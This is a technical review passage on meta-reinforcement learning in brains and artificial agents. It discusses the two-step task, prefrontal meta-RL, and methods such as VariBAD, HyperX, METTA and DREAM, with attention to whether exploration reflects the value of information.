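Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) had already shown in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that agents that never plan can produce the same pattern as a planner. They simulated several agents on a simplified two-step task. Common transitions occurred 80% of the time, and the two states' reward probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, swapped every 50 trials.

Even an ordinary model-free learner, whose learning rule ignores the transition, showed part of the pattern because of how the analysis sorts trials. When the agent chooses the correct action, 80% of trials end in either a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one, compared with 20% when it chooses the wrong action. Agents choose correctly more often when they already have a strong preference, so strong preferences are more common in these two groups of trials. The agent therefore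 repeats its choice more often after them, regardless of what it learned on the trial. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a known statistical correction removes this effect.

The correction doesn't help with the next agent, called reward-as-cue. It treats the place where it last got a reward, or failed to get one, as a signal for what to do next. After a reward in A, it chooses the action that usually leads to A. After no reward in A, it chooses the other action. It follows the same rule for B. These four fixed responses match the planner's column in every row, even though the agent doesn't predict where its actions lead. Its one telltale weakness is that only the most recent trial affects its choice.

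Their latent-state agent doesn't have this weakness. It combines evidence from many trials to estimate the probability that A is currently the better state, then takes the action it associates with whichever state is more likely to be better. It earned about as much as the planner and behaved very similarly. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to their choices, but they had 100,000 simulated trials from each agent.

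Some animals appear to infer hidden states in this way. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* (2020), 18 mice moved between two water ports, only one of which could give water at a time. An animal that infers which port is active should ignore the number of earlier rewards, because a single reward proves that the port was active. Early in training, mice that had received more rewards at a port put up with more failures before leaving it. This effect weakened over 12 days.

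Wang and colleagues accepted the objection in their 2016 paper. They cited Akam and colleagues and wrote that they suspected their network worked as a model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation.

There is good reason for that suspicion. A network trained for the 2018 paper went through 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, or a million trials, with transition probabilities that never changed, so it had ample opportunity to learn a fixed response to each belief about the better state. Akam and colleagues thought such strategies unlikely in most human studies, because people do only about 200 trials and learn the rules in advance. The task is still used with people, for instance in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025).

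Akam and colleagues proposed, as one remedy, occasionally reversing the transition probabilities, so that the action that usually led to A now usually leads to B. A planner can adapt by updating its model of the transitions, but a fixed response to rewards in A becomes wrong. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes an experiment that used such reversals for this purpose, but neither of the network studies used them.

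The task also has to make planning worthwhile. On the original version, Akam and colleagues' planner got a reward on 55.7% of trials and their simple model-free learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also reports simulations in which planning brought no advantage. On the simplified version, Akam and colleagues' planner got a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%. The larger difference gives an agent a reason to plan, but just as much reason to adopt a latent-state strategy.

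### The prefrontal cortex as a meta-RL system

In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain learns at two levels, as their networks do. In the standard account, the chemical messenger dopamine signals *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. This signal strengthens or weakens connections between neurons, making rewarded actions more likely.

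Two findings fit that account poorly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also track recent actions, rewards and values, as if there were a second learning system there. Dopamine signals also sometimes reflect values that an animal could only have inferred.

The proposal makes three assumptions. The first is that the prefrontal cortex and the deeper regions connected to it form a recurrent network, which receives information about past actions and rewards. The second is that dopamine trains this network's connections by a model-free method, and the third is that the animal faces a series of related tasks. Under these assumptions, dopamine slowly shapes the connections in an outer loop, and the trained network learns within each task through its activity, which is the inner loop.

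Wang and colleagues supported this with six simulations, including Harlow's task and the two-step task, that compared trained networks with published results from animals and people. In another simulation, the network chose between two targets in proportion to how often each gave a reward, as monkeys do, and its units carried information about the last action, the last reward and the current value. In a fourth, the network learned faster when reward probabilities were unstable, as people do.

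The fifth simulation addressed inferred values. Monkeys looked at one of two targets, only one of which gave juice at a time, and the rewarded target sometimes switched. Once a monkey had seen one target change, its dopamine response to the other also changed, before it had any new experience of that other target. The network's prediction errors changed in the same way.

In the last simulation, the researchers altered the prediction error the network received as an input, to imitate experiments that switch rats' dopamine neurons on or off. The network's choices shifted as the rats' had, even though its weights were frozen. Dopamine could therefore affect choices by carrying information about reward, without changing any connections.

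The two-step simulation went further than the one from 2016, but it does not show that the network plans. Its prediction errors closely followed those of a planning algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to the part that only a model-free algorithm would produce. But that planning algorithm worked by tracking which state was currently better. A latent-state agent with the same beliefs would expect the same rewards, so it should produce the same prediction errors. Choices also depended on several earlier trials, which counts against the reward-as-cue strategy but not the latent-state one.

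### Evidence since 2018

The most direct support comes from *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023), which studied part of the prefrontal cortex in mice. The mice chose between two water spouts whose probabilities of filling changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions they got better at following the changes.

Hattori and colleagues used light after every choice for 30 sessions to keep connections in this region from strengthening. The five treated mice learned the task more slowly than five control mice. In expert mice, the same treatment left trial-to-trial learning intact, but silencing the region impaired their choices. As the theory predicts, slow learning depended on changes in connections, while fast learning depended on activity. The experiment did not test whether dopamine provides the training signal.

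The evidence on dopamine is mixed. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, gave mice a two-step task. Dopamine signals reflected values inferred from the structure of the task, and rewards strongly affected the next choices. But activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the moment of the result did not change later choices. This fits the idea that fast learning takes place in cortical activity, but fits less well with the 2018 simulation in which altering the dopamine signal did shift choices.

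Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their results with a model in which the cortex learns by predicting what the animal will observe, while reward prediction errors train only the deeper regions. So the cortex might learn to learn quickly without dopamine training it. But the experiment can't rule out a slow training role for dopamine, because it measured only short-term effects on choices.

Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded prefrontal neurons in four rats over weeks of foraging in three patches. A patch's rewards declined while a rat stayed in it and recovered when the rat went elsewhere. As the rats learned this rule, their prefrontal activity began to shift while they were travelling to a new patch, before they received any reward there. The recordings support the claim that learning a rule reshapes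 prefrontal activity, but they don't identify the signal that causes this change.

### The same problem with exploratory choices

Choices that look like exploration can mislead in the same way as choices that look like planning. In Hattori and colleagues' task, water stayed at a spout until the mouse collected it, so a spout became more likely to hold water the longer it went unvisited. Suppose one spout fills with probability 0.525 per trial and the other with 0.175. After four trials without a visit, the poorer spout holds water with probability 1 − 0.825⁴, or about 0.54, so choosing it gives the better chance of immediate reward.

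The researchers also trained recurrent networks on this task, and the networks learned to switch away from the side they had recently chosen, regardless of the reward it had given. Switching gives up no immediate reward, because the water accumulates and the spout they switch to is more likely to hold it. Someone who did not know this might call the behaviour directed exploration, since the networks favoured the option they had sampled least.

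The rats in Sun and colleagues' study came to make short visits to a poorer patch before returning to the best one, and they often returned even after finding a reward there. If such a visit lowers the rat's immediate reward, the rat is giving up that reward for a later gain, but the gain comes from letting the best patch recover, not from learning anything.

The way researchers sort trials can also distort measures of exploration. An agent that chooses freely keeps returning to options that have given high rewards, so the options it knows least are often those that looked poor. If it avoids them, it may be avoiding low rewards rather than unfamiliar options. In the horizon task, a bandit experiment for people, experimenters address this problem by dictating the first few choices.

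Near-optimal behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it either. Binz and colleagues argue that a meta-learned network can reproduce any behaviour that a Bayesian model explains, so matching such a model doesn't show that an agent calculates the value of information.

As a test, researchers could train new versions of Hattori and colleagues' networks on spouts that do not accumulate water. Neglecting a spout would then not make it more likely to give water, so alternation to collect accumulated water should disappear. If the networks still alternated, researchers could vary the number of trials left to see whether the switching depended on having time to use the information it provided.

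## Searching for a hidden goal in mazes and dark rooms

In a maze, an agent has to move to gather information, and each step changes which places it can check next. Many of the best-known examples of trained exploration come from tasks like this, where the agent looks for a goal it can't see and later has to find it again.

### Two runs through the same maze

Duan and colleagues built an early version in 2016. Their agent saw a randomly generated maze only through camera images and had to find a red block. It received +1 for reaching the block, −0.04 for every time step and −0.001 for hitting a wall. It had two episodes of up to 250 steps in each maze. Between episodes, the walls and the block stayed in place and the network kept its memory. They trained the agent on 1,000 mazes of 5 by 5 cells and tested it on 1,000 new ones and on larger mazes with a longer time limit.

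| | 5×5, first episode | 5×5, second episode | 9×9, first episode | 9×9, second episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in successful runs | 52.4 | 39.1 | 180.1 | 151.8 |
| Success rate | 99.3% | 99.6% | 97.1% | 96.7% |

The second run was no longer than the first in 91.7% of the small mazes and 71.4% of the large ones. An agent with no memory would be as likely to speed up as to slow down, so it would score a little over 50%. The network therefore used what it had seen, but it sometimes forgot where the block was and searched again. Over three further episodes, its runs in the small mazes lengthened slightly, to about 43 steps. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

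The second run was about 13 steps shorter, which raised the reward by 0.53. But the agent gave up almost no reward to achieve this. Each step reduced the reward by 0.04 whether the agent explored, retraced its path or stood still, and only bumping into walls carried an extra penalty. The agent also had to find the block in the first episode to collect that episode's reward, so it learned the location for the second episode as a by-product.

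### How VariBAD represents what it doesn't know

Duan and colleagues' network learned what to remember without separate training for its memory. VariBAD, which Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2019, has three parts and trains the agent's memory separately to represent a belief about the task.

The *encoder* is a recurrent network that reads the states, actions and rewards so far. It outputs the mean and variance of a bell-shaped distribution over m, a short list of numbers that represents the task. A wide distribution means the agent is still unsure which task it faces.

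The *decoder* takes a value of m drawn from that distribution and predicts the rewards and state changes of the entire lifetime, including steps the agent has not yet taken. The researchers can score these predictions because the whole lifetime has been recorded by the time they update the network. Since the decoder must predict the future as well as the past, the encoder has to store both what happened and what it implies about places the agent hasn't visited.

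The *policy* uses the agent's current state and the encoder's mean and variance to choose an action. Together, these inputs approximate the pair (x, b) from the Bayes-adaptive equation.

Training maximizes the following sum, averaged over tasks:

J + λ Σₜ ELBOₜ

J is the expected total reward over the lifetime, and λ sets the weight of the belief term. For each step t, that term is

ELBOₜ = E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q(m | hₜ) ‖ q(m | hₜ₋₁))

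Here hₜ is everything the agent has seen up to step t, q is the encoder's distribution, and τ is the full record of the lifetime's states and rewards. The first part is high when the decoder gives a high probability to what happened. The second part, the KL divergence, measures how far the belief moved in one step. Subtracting it discourages the encoder from changing its belief unless the change improves the predictions. The name stands for evidence lower bound, because the sum never exceeds the log-probability that the whole model gives to the record.

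The policy receives no reward for gathering information, though this formula might look like one. In their experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder on prediction and the policy on task reward, with separate optimizers, and did not let the reward signal alter the encoder. A better belief helped the policy only if it led to more task reward. VariBAD therefore has a cumulative-reward objective. It doesn't use the decoder after training.

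### Four episodes in a 5 by 5 grid

Zintgraf and colleagues first tried the method on a grid of 25 cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. It receives +1 for every step it spends on the goal and −0.1 for every step anywhere else. It can't see the goal, which may be in any cell except those around the start. After 15 steps the agent goes back to the corner, and the goal stays where it was. A lifetime is four such episodes, or 60 steps. (The main text gives 45, an arithmetic slip that the appendix corrects.)

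Researchers often call a task like this a dark room because the agent knows its own coordinates but can learn where the goal is only from a reward.

The paper compares VariBAD with two hand-coded searchers and with an agent that already knows where the goal is. The Bayes-optimal searcher does as well as the informed agent from the second episode onward. VariBAD reaches that level in the third episode. Posterior sampling, which is Thompson sampling applied to whole tasks, needs six episodes because it goes directly to one guessed cell after another and often crosses cells it has already ruled out.

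The Bayes-optimal searcher's speed depends on planning across episodes. If the goal can't be in the start cell or its three neighbours, 21 cells remain. The first step lands on one of those neighbours, so a 15-step episode can check at most 14 of the 21, leaving 7. A shortest route from the start to the opposite corner can pass through exactly 7 possible goal cells. The searcher can therefore check the other 14 in the first episode, without revisiting any, and walk this route in the second. If the goal is on the route, the searcher reaches it as quickly as if it had known the location.

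VariBAD learned this exact solution in 4 of 20 training runs. Recurrent networks like those of Duan and colleagues never did, though both methods came very close to its reward. In the runs that fell short, the cells left to search in the second episode did not all lie on one shortest route. When the agents continued past the four episodes used in training, the recurrent network's reward fell, while VariBAD's held steady.

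They could also read VariBAD's belief from the decoder, which gives each cell a probability of holding the goal. The probability dropped to about zero for cells the agent had visited, and the belief settled once the agent found the goal. In the journal version of the paper, Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues note that these probabilities are not perfectly calibrated and are generally slightly too high.

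### Why the search costs nothing

Before the agent knows where the goal is, it earns −0.1 for each step it stands still. If k cells could still hold the goal, stepping into one of them earns 1 with probability 1/k and −0.1 otherwise, for an average of −0.1 + 1.1/k. With 21 cells left, this is about −0.05. Entering a new cell is therefore the greedy action whenever one is a single step away. When all of them are farther away, every move earns −0.1, so the agent gives up no immediate reward by heading for the nearest one.

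Once the Bayes-optimal searcher finds the goal, staying there is both the greedy and the best action, because no cell gives more reward. So it never gives up expected immediate reward during the 60 steps. It plans ahead only in choosing the order in which to check equally likely cells. An agent that steps back into an empty cell when a new one is available gives up 1.1/k in expected immediate reward.

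A dark room with no penalty for moving has the same property. If every cell except the goal gives a reward of 0, moving and standing still both earn 0 until the agent finds the goal.

A small reward at a known place would change this. Suppose the agent's starting cell gives a reward of 0.3 per step until the agent leaves, and never again after that. The hidden goal gives 1 per step and is equally likely to be in any of ten cells, and the agent can check one cell per step. The first step of the search yields −0.1 + 1.1/10 = 0.01 on average, so the agent gives up an average of 0.29 on that step by leaving.

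| Steps left | Stay on the small reward | Search for the goal | Stay on a cell that pays −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.36 | −0.30 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 1.71 | −0.60 |
| 7 | 2.10 | 2.38 | −0.70 |
| 15 | 4.50 | 10.05 | −1.50 |

With the small reward present, searching is worthwhile only if at least 7 steps remain. Without it, searching is better at every horizon, as the last column shows, so the decision to search doesn't show how the agent values information. A researcher could also vary the size of the small reward. The agent should give up any reward below 0.34 per step to search when 7 steps are left, and any reward below 0.67 when 15 are left. An agent whose limit rose in this way would be giving up more reward when it had longer to use what it found.

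### Leaving a goal that already pays

Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, tested VariBAD on a grid where gathering information does mean giving up immediate reward. Three small rooms stand in a row, joined by corridors, and the agent starts in the middle one. The first goal is in a corner of the middle room and gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stands on it. Reaching it unlocks a second goal, worth 10, in the outer room on the same side. Reaching the second unlocks a third, worth 100, back in the middle room. All other cells give a reward of −0.1. The agent sees only its own position and has 50 steps.

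VariBAD learned to find the first goal and stay there, although it should have gone on to search for the second. Staying earned 1 per step and searching lost 0.1, so each step of searching would have reduced its total reward by 1.1. Even 12 steps of fruitless searching would have reduced it by 13.2, and two steps on the second goal would have more than made up for that.

The problem arose in training. To learn that leaving can bring more reward, an agent has to leave, find the next goal and connect the two. It must do this often enough to learn, even though it loses reward each time it leaves without finding the next goal. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore separate the exploring an agent should do within a task from the exploring it must do during training to discover a good way of searching. They call the second *meta-exploration*.

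Their remedy, called HyperX, adds two bonuses to the reward during training. The first is for novelty, measured on the pair of position and belief:

r = ‖f(x, b) − g(x, b)‖²

The network g is random and never changes. The network f learns to copy g's output on the pairs the agent has encountered, so f's error is small for familiar pairs and large for new ones. Because the belief is part of the pair, a familiar cell counts as new again once the agent has learned something about the task.

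Early in training, the belief carries little information, so this bonus alone can mislead the agent. The second bonus equals the decoder's error in predicting the latest reward and state, and it draws the agent to places where the belief still needs training data.

| Training method | Where the agent ends up | Reward per step there |
|---|---|---|
| VariBAD | first goal | 1 |
| VariBAD with a novelty bonus for position only | second goal | 10 |
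| HyperX | third goal | 100 |

The bonus for position alone fails at the last stage because the third goal is in the middle room, which the agent has already explored. With HyperX, finding the second goal changes the agent's belief, so the middle room becomes worth visiting again. The comparison is based on three training runs per method.

HyperX reduces the weight of both bonuses during training, as Wang and colleagues did with the entropy bonus in the eleven-armed bandit. Eventually, the agent has to gain enough task reward by leaving the first goal to make up for the reward it gives up.

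But the agent gains more than information by leaving the first goal. An agent with a complete map would also leave, because the second goal gives ten times the reward, and it would lose the same 1.1 on every step. Only the extra steps spent checking wrong corners come from not knowing where the second goal is. The researchers also gave the agent 50 steps every time, so a fixed rule of always moving on would do as well as weighing the lost reward against the possible gain. They could have tested whether the agent was following such a rule by letting it reach the first goal with only a few steps left, when it should stay.

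### Finding out and then using it

Another of Zintgraf and colleagues' tasks separates collecting information from using it. A simulated two-legged runner has 200 steps to find out whether it should run forward or backward. Within 5 units of the start, it receives only a small penalty for effort. Beyond that, it also earns reward for speed in the right direction and loses reward for speed in the wrong one. The best strategy is to run more than 5 units in one direction and turn around if it is the wrong one. Searching gives up a little immediate reward, because a runner that stays still avoids the penalty for effort.

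VariBAD's average return was −1.1 and HyperX's was 819.6. The researchers then gave an agent the exactly correct belief at every step, so it didn't have to learn inference. It still scored −3.0 without a bonus, but 824 with the novelty bonus on position and belief. Correct beliefs alone were evidently not enough for the agent to learn to gather information.

With a bonus for position alone, this agent reached 639. Some of the policies trained that way left the central zone, discovered that the direction was wrong, came back and stopped. They had learned which way to go, but training had given them no incentive to try the far side with their new belief.

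The researchers also trained VariBAD with a bonus for information gain, taken from a method called MetaCURE, and it scored −0.3. The bonus rewarded the runner for reaching the edge of the zone, where the first informative reward arrives, but not for anything it did afterwards. Adding the bonus for new pairs of position and belief raised the score to 811. An agent rewarded for gathering information can thus learn to collect it without using it to earn later reward.

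The 5 by 5 grid provides only limited evidence about how VariBAD performs in general. In their review of the field, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) write that nobody has demonstrated or proved VariBAD's Bayes-optimality on more sophisticated sets of tasks. They cite a comparison on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, in which its success rate varied between 0.5 and 0.8. The HyperX paper reports that VariBAD succeeded every time in its first episode on two of the simpler Meta-World tasks. On a harder one, picking up an object and placing it, VariBAD learned something in only 6 of 20 training runs and HyperX in 9. Both methods fail in Dark Treasure Rooms, a harsher kind of dark room where exploring loses reward at first.

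### What few revisits can show

An agent that searches systematically can cover new ground much faster than one that moves at random. On a ring of 20 cells, an agent that steps left or right at random needs 190 steps on average to visit every cell, while one that never turns back needs 19. If a trained agent covers new ground at close to the faster rate, noise in its choices can't explain its search.

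Habit could still explain the search. The agent that never turns back on the ring needs neither a belief nor a memory. VariBAD's grid has the same problem, because the layout is always the same and every cell the agent checks before the goal gives the same result, −0.1. The best search is therefore one fixed sequence of moves, which the agent abandons when it finds the goal. A network could store that sequence much as it could store "pull arm 11 first". To test whether the agent uses a belief or a stored route, researchers could tell it at the start that certain cells are empty. An agent that acts on its belief would skip those cells, while one following a stored route would walk through them anyway. Duan and colleagues' mazes are better for ruling out habit, since the walls differ each time and no single route would work.

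Revisits became an explicit measure in October 2026 with *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to find a hidden goal in a maze of 7 by 7 cells. Reaching the goal earns +1 and ends the episode, and nothing else is rewarded. The goal is at least ten cells from the start by the shortest route. A lifetime lasts ten episodes of up to 500 steps each, and the researchers tested the agents on 24 combinations of start and goal held out of training.

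METTA has two kinds of memory. Within an episode, it uses a small network whose weights change at every step as it learns to predict one encoding of the agent's latest experience from another. At the end of the episode, it stores a summary and resets this network, and in later episodes it retrieves the most relevant summaries. The rest of the agent's weights stay fixed during testing. Najar and colleagues compared it with ECET and TrMRL, two agents built on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They measured the share of open cells each agent visited and the overlap between consecutive episodes, which is the number of cells visited in both divided by the number visited in either.

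| Agent | Share of maze visited | Overlap between episodes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 194.8 |
| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427.3 |
| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373.4 |

TrMRL's overlap of 1.000 means it visited exactly the same cells in every episode, so it was neither wandering at random nor learning from its failures. METTA covered more of the maze in about half the steps. Najar and colleagues removed the randomness from METTA's actions during testing, so its new routes in later episodes probably came from its memory. Two further experiments support this. METTA's success on held-out mazes fell sharply when they switched off the updates to its within-episode memory, and it learned much more slowly without the summaries of earlier episodes.

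The overlap score is harder to interpret than the researchers suggest, because a good agent should repeat itself once it knows the way. Suppose an agent visits 20 cells in its first episode, finds the goal, and then takes a ten-cell shortest route through cells it already knows in each of the other nine. The first pair of episodes overlaps by 10/20, or 0.5, and the remaining eight pairs by 1. The average is 0.94, which is higher than METTA's score and about the same as ECET's. A random walker could also score low without remembering anything.

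Splitting each lifetime at the moment the agent first reaches the goal would be more informative. Before that moment, researchers could count how often it enters a cell it has already ruled out when an unvisited one is just as close. Afterwards, they could count how often it leaves the best route it knows. In this maze, the agent can give up immediate reward to explore only after it has found the goal, when trying an unknown shortcut may delay a reward it could otherwise be sure of. Before then, no move earns anything, so it gives up nothing by searching widely.

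## Making a detour to read a map or a sign

In a dark room, an agent learns where the goal is by stepping onto it, so every step that gathers information is also an attempt to collect the reward. A map gives information but no reward, so an agent that learns to visit it first can't be going there to collect the reward.

In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) built several tasks of this kind. Their agent has one episode to explore a task and then must earn reward in later episodes on the same task. They trained it with a new method, DREAM, because existing methods rarely learned to make the detour.

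### Exploring and using the result depend on each other

Most meta-RL methods train exploration and exploitation together, using the reward the agent earns at the end. Suppose an untrained agent happens to walk to the map in its first episode. It can't use what the map shows yet, so its second episode goes badly, and training makes it less likely to visit the map again. The agent then has fewer chances to learn what the map means. Liu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

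One illustration uses eight equally likely tasks with the same eight actions, and the agent chooses one action per episode. In the first episode, one particular action reveals which task the agent is in, and the other seven reveal nothing. In the second episode, one action gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, and the rewarded action is different in each task. An agent that has identified the task can earn 1, while an agent that hasn't can earn only 1/8 on average.

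A simple version of RL² scores each first action by the best reward the agent has learned to get after it. For the revealing action to score well, the agent must take it and then choose the right second action. An agent that chooses at random does this once in 64 lifetimes, and it must do so in each of the eight tasks, which takes about 1,390 lifetimes on average. An agent that usually follows its current scores learns even more slowly, because the revealing action starts with a low score. If it acts at random 10% of the time, it may try that action only once in 80 lifetimes.

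DREAM scores the first action by how well its result identifies the task. It can learn from a single try that the revealing action identifies the task, whatever the agent does next. With the same random choices, DREAM's scores favour the right action after fewer than 40 lifetimes on average. Liu and colleagues prove that this advantage grows exponentially with the number of choices in an episode.

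### How DREAM works

DREAM needs a label for each training task. The label is arbitrary, like a serial number, and the agent doesn't have it during testing. The method trains four networks.

The *encoder* turns the label, μ, into a short list of numbers, z, with some noise added. The *exploitation policy* receives z and learns to earn task reward. Since the label identifies the task, this policy can learn which bus to ride, for example, before the agent has learned to explore. Training adjusts both networks to maximize

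E[return] − λ I(z; μ)

I(z; μ) is the mutual information between z and the label μ, which measures how much z reveals about the label, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty, called an *information bottleneck*, pushes the encoder to drop any detail that doesn't help the exploitation policy earn reward.

The *decoder* reads the record of the exploration episode and predicts z. The *exploration policy* then learns to make that prediction more accurate. Its reward at step t is

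rₜ = log q(z | hₜ₊₁) − log q(z | hₜ) − c

Here hₜ is everything the agent has seen up to step t, q is the probability the decoder gives to the correct encoding, and c is a small constant that discourages wasted steps. Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the decoder's final log-probability minus its initial one, minus c for each step.

In a new task, the agent explores, the decoder produces an encoding from what the agent saw, and the exploitation policy uses that encoding to choose actions. To prepare the exploitation policy for this, the researchers gave it the decoder's encoding instead of the encoder's in every other training lifetime.

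### Buses, fridges and a coloured sign

In the first task, the agent has to reach one of four possible goals on a grid in each episode. It gets −0.1 for every step until it arrives and +1 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Four coloured buses each lead to a place near a different goal. Their destinations can be arranged in 24 ways, and the arrangement stays fixed within a task. In one version, touching a map reveals the arrangement. Another version has no map but adds grey buses that never help the agent reach a goal.

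If a decoder started with equal probabilities for the 24 arrangements, riding one coloured bus would leave 6 possibilities, riding a second would leave 2, and riding a third would leave 1. The exploration policy would earn log 4 (1.39), log 3 (1.10) and log 2 (0.69) for these rides, and nothing for a fourth. DREAM's trained agent rode three of the four coloured buses and inferred where the last one went. In the version with a map, reading it would earn the full log 24 (3.18) at once. The agent in that version went to the map and then ended the exploration episode, although it also took one unnecessary bus ride.

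In the cooking task, three fridges each hold one of four ingredients, and the agent must put two ingredients in a pot in the recipe's order. It finds out what a fridge contains by picking up its ingredient. DREAM's agent checked every fridge and then fetched the right ingredients directly, even in the one arrangement out of 64 that the researchers had kept out of training.

The last task takes place in a three-dimensional room that the agent sees only through images. The agent is told whether to collect a key or a block, but the colour it needs appears only on a sign behind a barrier. It receives a reward of +1 for collecting the right object, −1 for collecting a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

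Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with four other methods. E-RL² is a version of RL² that ignores rewards from exploration episodes. IMPORT uses the task labels to train the agent's memory, but still trains exploration and exploitation together. VariBAD trains a belief to predict rewards and state changes. For PEARL, which uses Thompson sampling, the researchers calculated the best score it could reach with perfect knowledge of how to solve each task.

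| Method | Bus grid | Cooking | Coloured sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | best possible return | near-optimal | reads the sign and solves the task |
| E-RL² | same as without exploring | return 3.8 times lower than DREAM's | return near 0 |
| IMPORT | same as without exploring | worse than E-RL² | return near 0 |
| VariBAD | same as without exploring, after slower training | learns slowly | return near 0 |
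| PEARL, upper bound | below the best possible | below the best possible | below the best possible |

The upper bound for PEARL is low because Thompson sampling always chooses actions as if the arrangement were known. An agent that knows the arrangement needs only one bus to reach its goal, so it has no reason to ride several buses or visit the map.

E-RL² is the most informative comparison because it could also explore without losing any counted reward. It still failed, which suggests that the main obstacle was the dependence between exploring and exploiting.

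### What the detour costs

In the bus grid, DREAM's agent loses 0.1 reward on each step to the map and then ends the episode without collecting the reward at the goal. An observer would count this as a large sacrifice, but DREAM's free-exploration objective excludes reward earned while exploring. The detour therefore uses some of the agent's exploration time but gives up no reward that the objective counts.

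The exploration policy does have a small penalty of its own, c, which was 0.01 per step in this task. With an exact decoder, it would gain 3.18 by reading the map, so even a detour of 100 steps, five times the length of the episode, would be worthwhile. The penalty may affect which source of information the agent chooses, but it is far too small to test whether the agent would do without the information.

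An agent that walks round the barrier to read the coloured sign gives up no immediate reward, even if every episode counts, because that task has no penalty for moving and the researchers set c to 0. If the agent doesn't read the sign, guessing among the three colours earns it 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33 on average, so its best choice is to leave the objects alone and earn 0, as the other trained agents did. After reading the sign, it can earn 1.

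The bus grid could be a real test if the first episode's rewards counted. If visiting the map adds d steps to the first episode, and knowing the buses saves s steps in each of N later episodes, the agent loses 0.1d and gains 0.1sN, so the detour is worthwhile only when d is less than sN. If the information saves 5 steps per episode, the agent should accept up to 4 extra steps when one more episode follows, and up to 19 when four follow. An agent that sought information for later use would go further to reach the map when it had more episodes left. DREAM's exploration policy would go equally far in both cases, because its reward doesn't depend on N.

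### A means for the system and an end for the policy

The exploration policy is trained to gather information as an end in itself rather than as a means to task reward. There is a good case that the system as a whole gathers information as a means to task reward, because the encoder determines which information the exploration policy should look for, and it learns this from task reward.

The researchers tested this link by removing the bottleneck. In the version with grey buses, the encoding then included where those buses went, although this never helped the agent reach a goal. The exploration policy rode the grey buses too, ran out of time to try all the coloured ones, and left the agent with a low return. This behaviour is expected from the policy's reward, because the grey buses also have 24 possible arrangements, so learning all their destinations is worth the same 3.18 as learning those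 of the coloured buses. Removing the bottleneck made little difference in the tasks without useless information.

The bottleneck therefore makes the agent look for relevant information, but not necessarily the most valuable information. Suppose a task has two signs and the agent has time to read only one. The first distinguishes eight possibilities and would raise the agent's later reward by 0.1. The second distinguishes two and would raise it by 1. If the encoding keeps both facts, the exploration policy earns log 8 ≈ 2.08 for reading the first sign and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for reading the second, so it would read the first, although the second is worth ten times as much.

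Liu and colleagues prove that DREAM's two objectives together lead to the highest possible return, but they assume that the exploration episode is long enough to gather everything relevant. With that much time, the agent never has to choose between the signs. When time is short, a larger λ might help by making the encoder drop facts that add little reward, but it can also make the encoder drop too much. DREAM did nearly as well as possible with λ at 0.1 or 1, but not at 3.

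The same exploration reward also suits problems where the only goal is to gather information. *Giving Feedback on Interactive Student Programs with Meta-Exploration* (2022) describes an agent that explores student-written programs so that a classifier can give feedback on them. The classifier's prediction replaces the later episode, and the reward for that prediction is the number of feedback labels the classifier gets right.

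### Reading a floor plan when other methods are slower

Liu, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Embodied Language Learning as a Byproduct of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to varying the value of a detour. They put an agent in a building with 12 rooms, where it received a reward of −0.1 per step until it reached a blue office, which gave +1. A floor plan showed where the office was, either in words or as a picture. The agent saw both versions only as images and received no task reward for looking at them.

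The agent again had one free episode to explore. The researchers point out that checking every room in that episode is as good as reading the plan, because only the time taken in the second episode counts. DREAM's agent learned to read the plan anyway and then walk straight to the office. RL², VariBAD and IMPORT checked only some of the rooms and often entered the wrong office later.

The agent did use what it read. It found the right office from descriptions that the researchers had left out of training, and almost always did so in a building with the rooms twice as far apart. When a description chained together an unfamiliar number of directions, such as "above the office left of" another one, the agent reached the right office only about 37% of the time, and the right office or a neighbouring one 80% of the time.

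The researchers also varied the number of training tasks from 5 to 500. With five tasks, the agent checked a few rooms instead of reading the plan, because that was enough to tell the tasks apart. With more tasks, it read the plan. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agent learns to read when "the information value of reading is high".

They use the term differently from the definition here. Finding the blue office was worth the same later reward however many tasks there were. The number of tasks changed how quickly the agent could get the same information by checking rooms. The result shows that training favours the faster source, which fits DREAM's exploration reward, but it doesn't show that an agent gives up more for more useful information. Each number of tasks also required training a separate agent, so no single agent adjusted its behaviour to the value of the information.

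### A viewpoint that costs reward to reach

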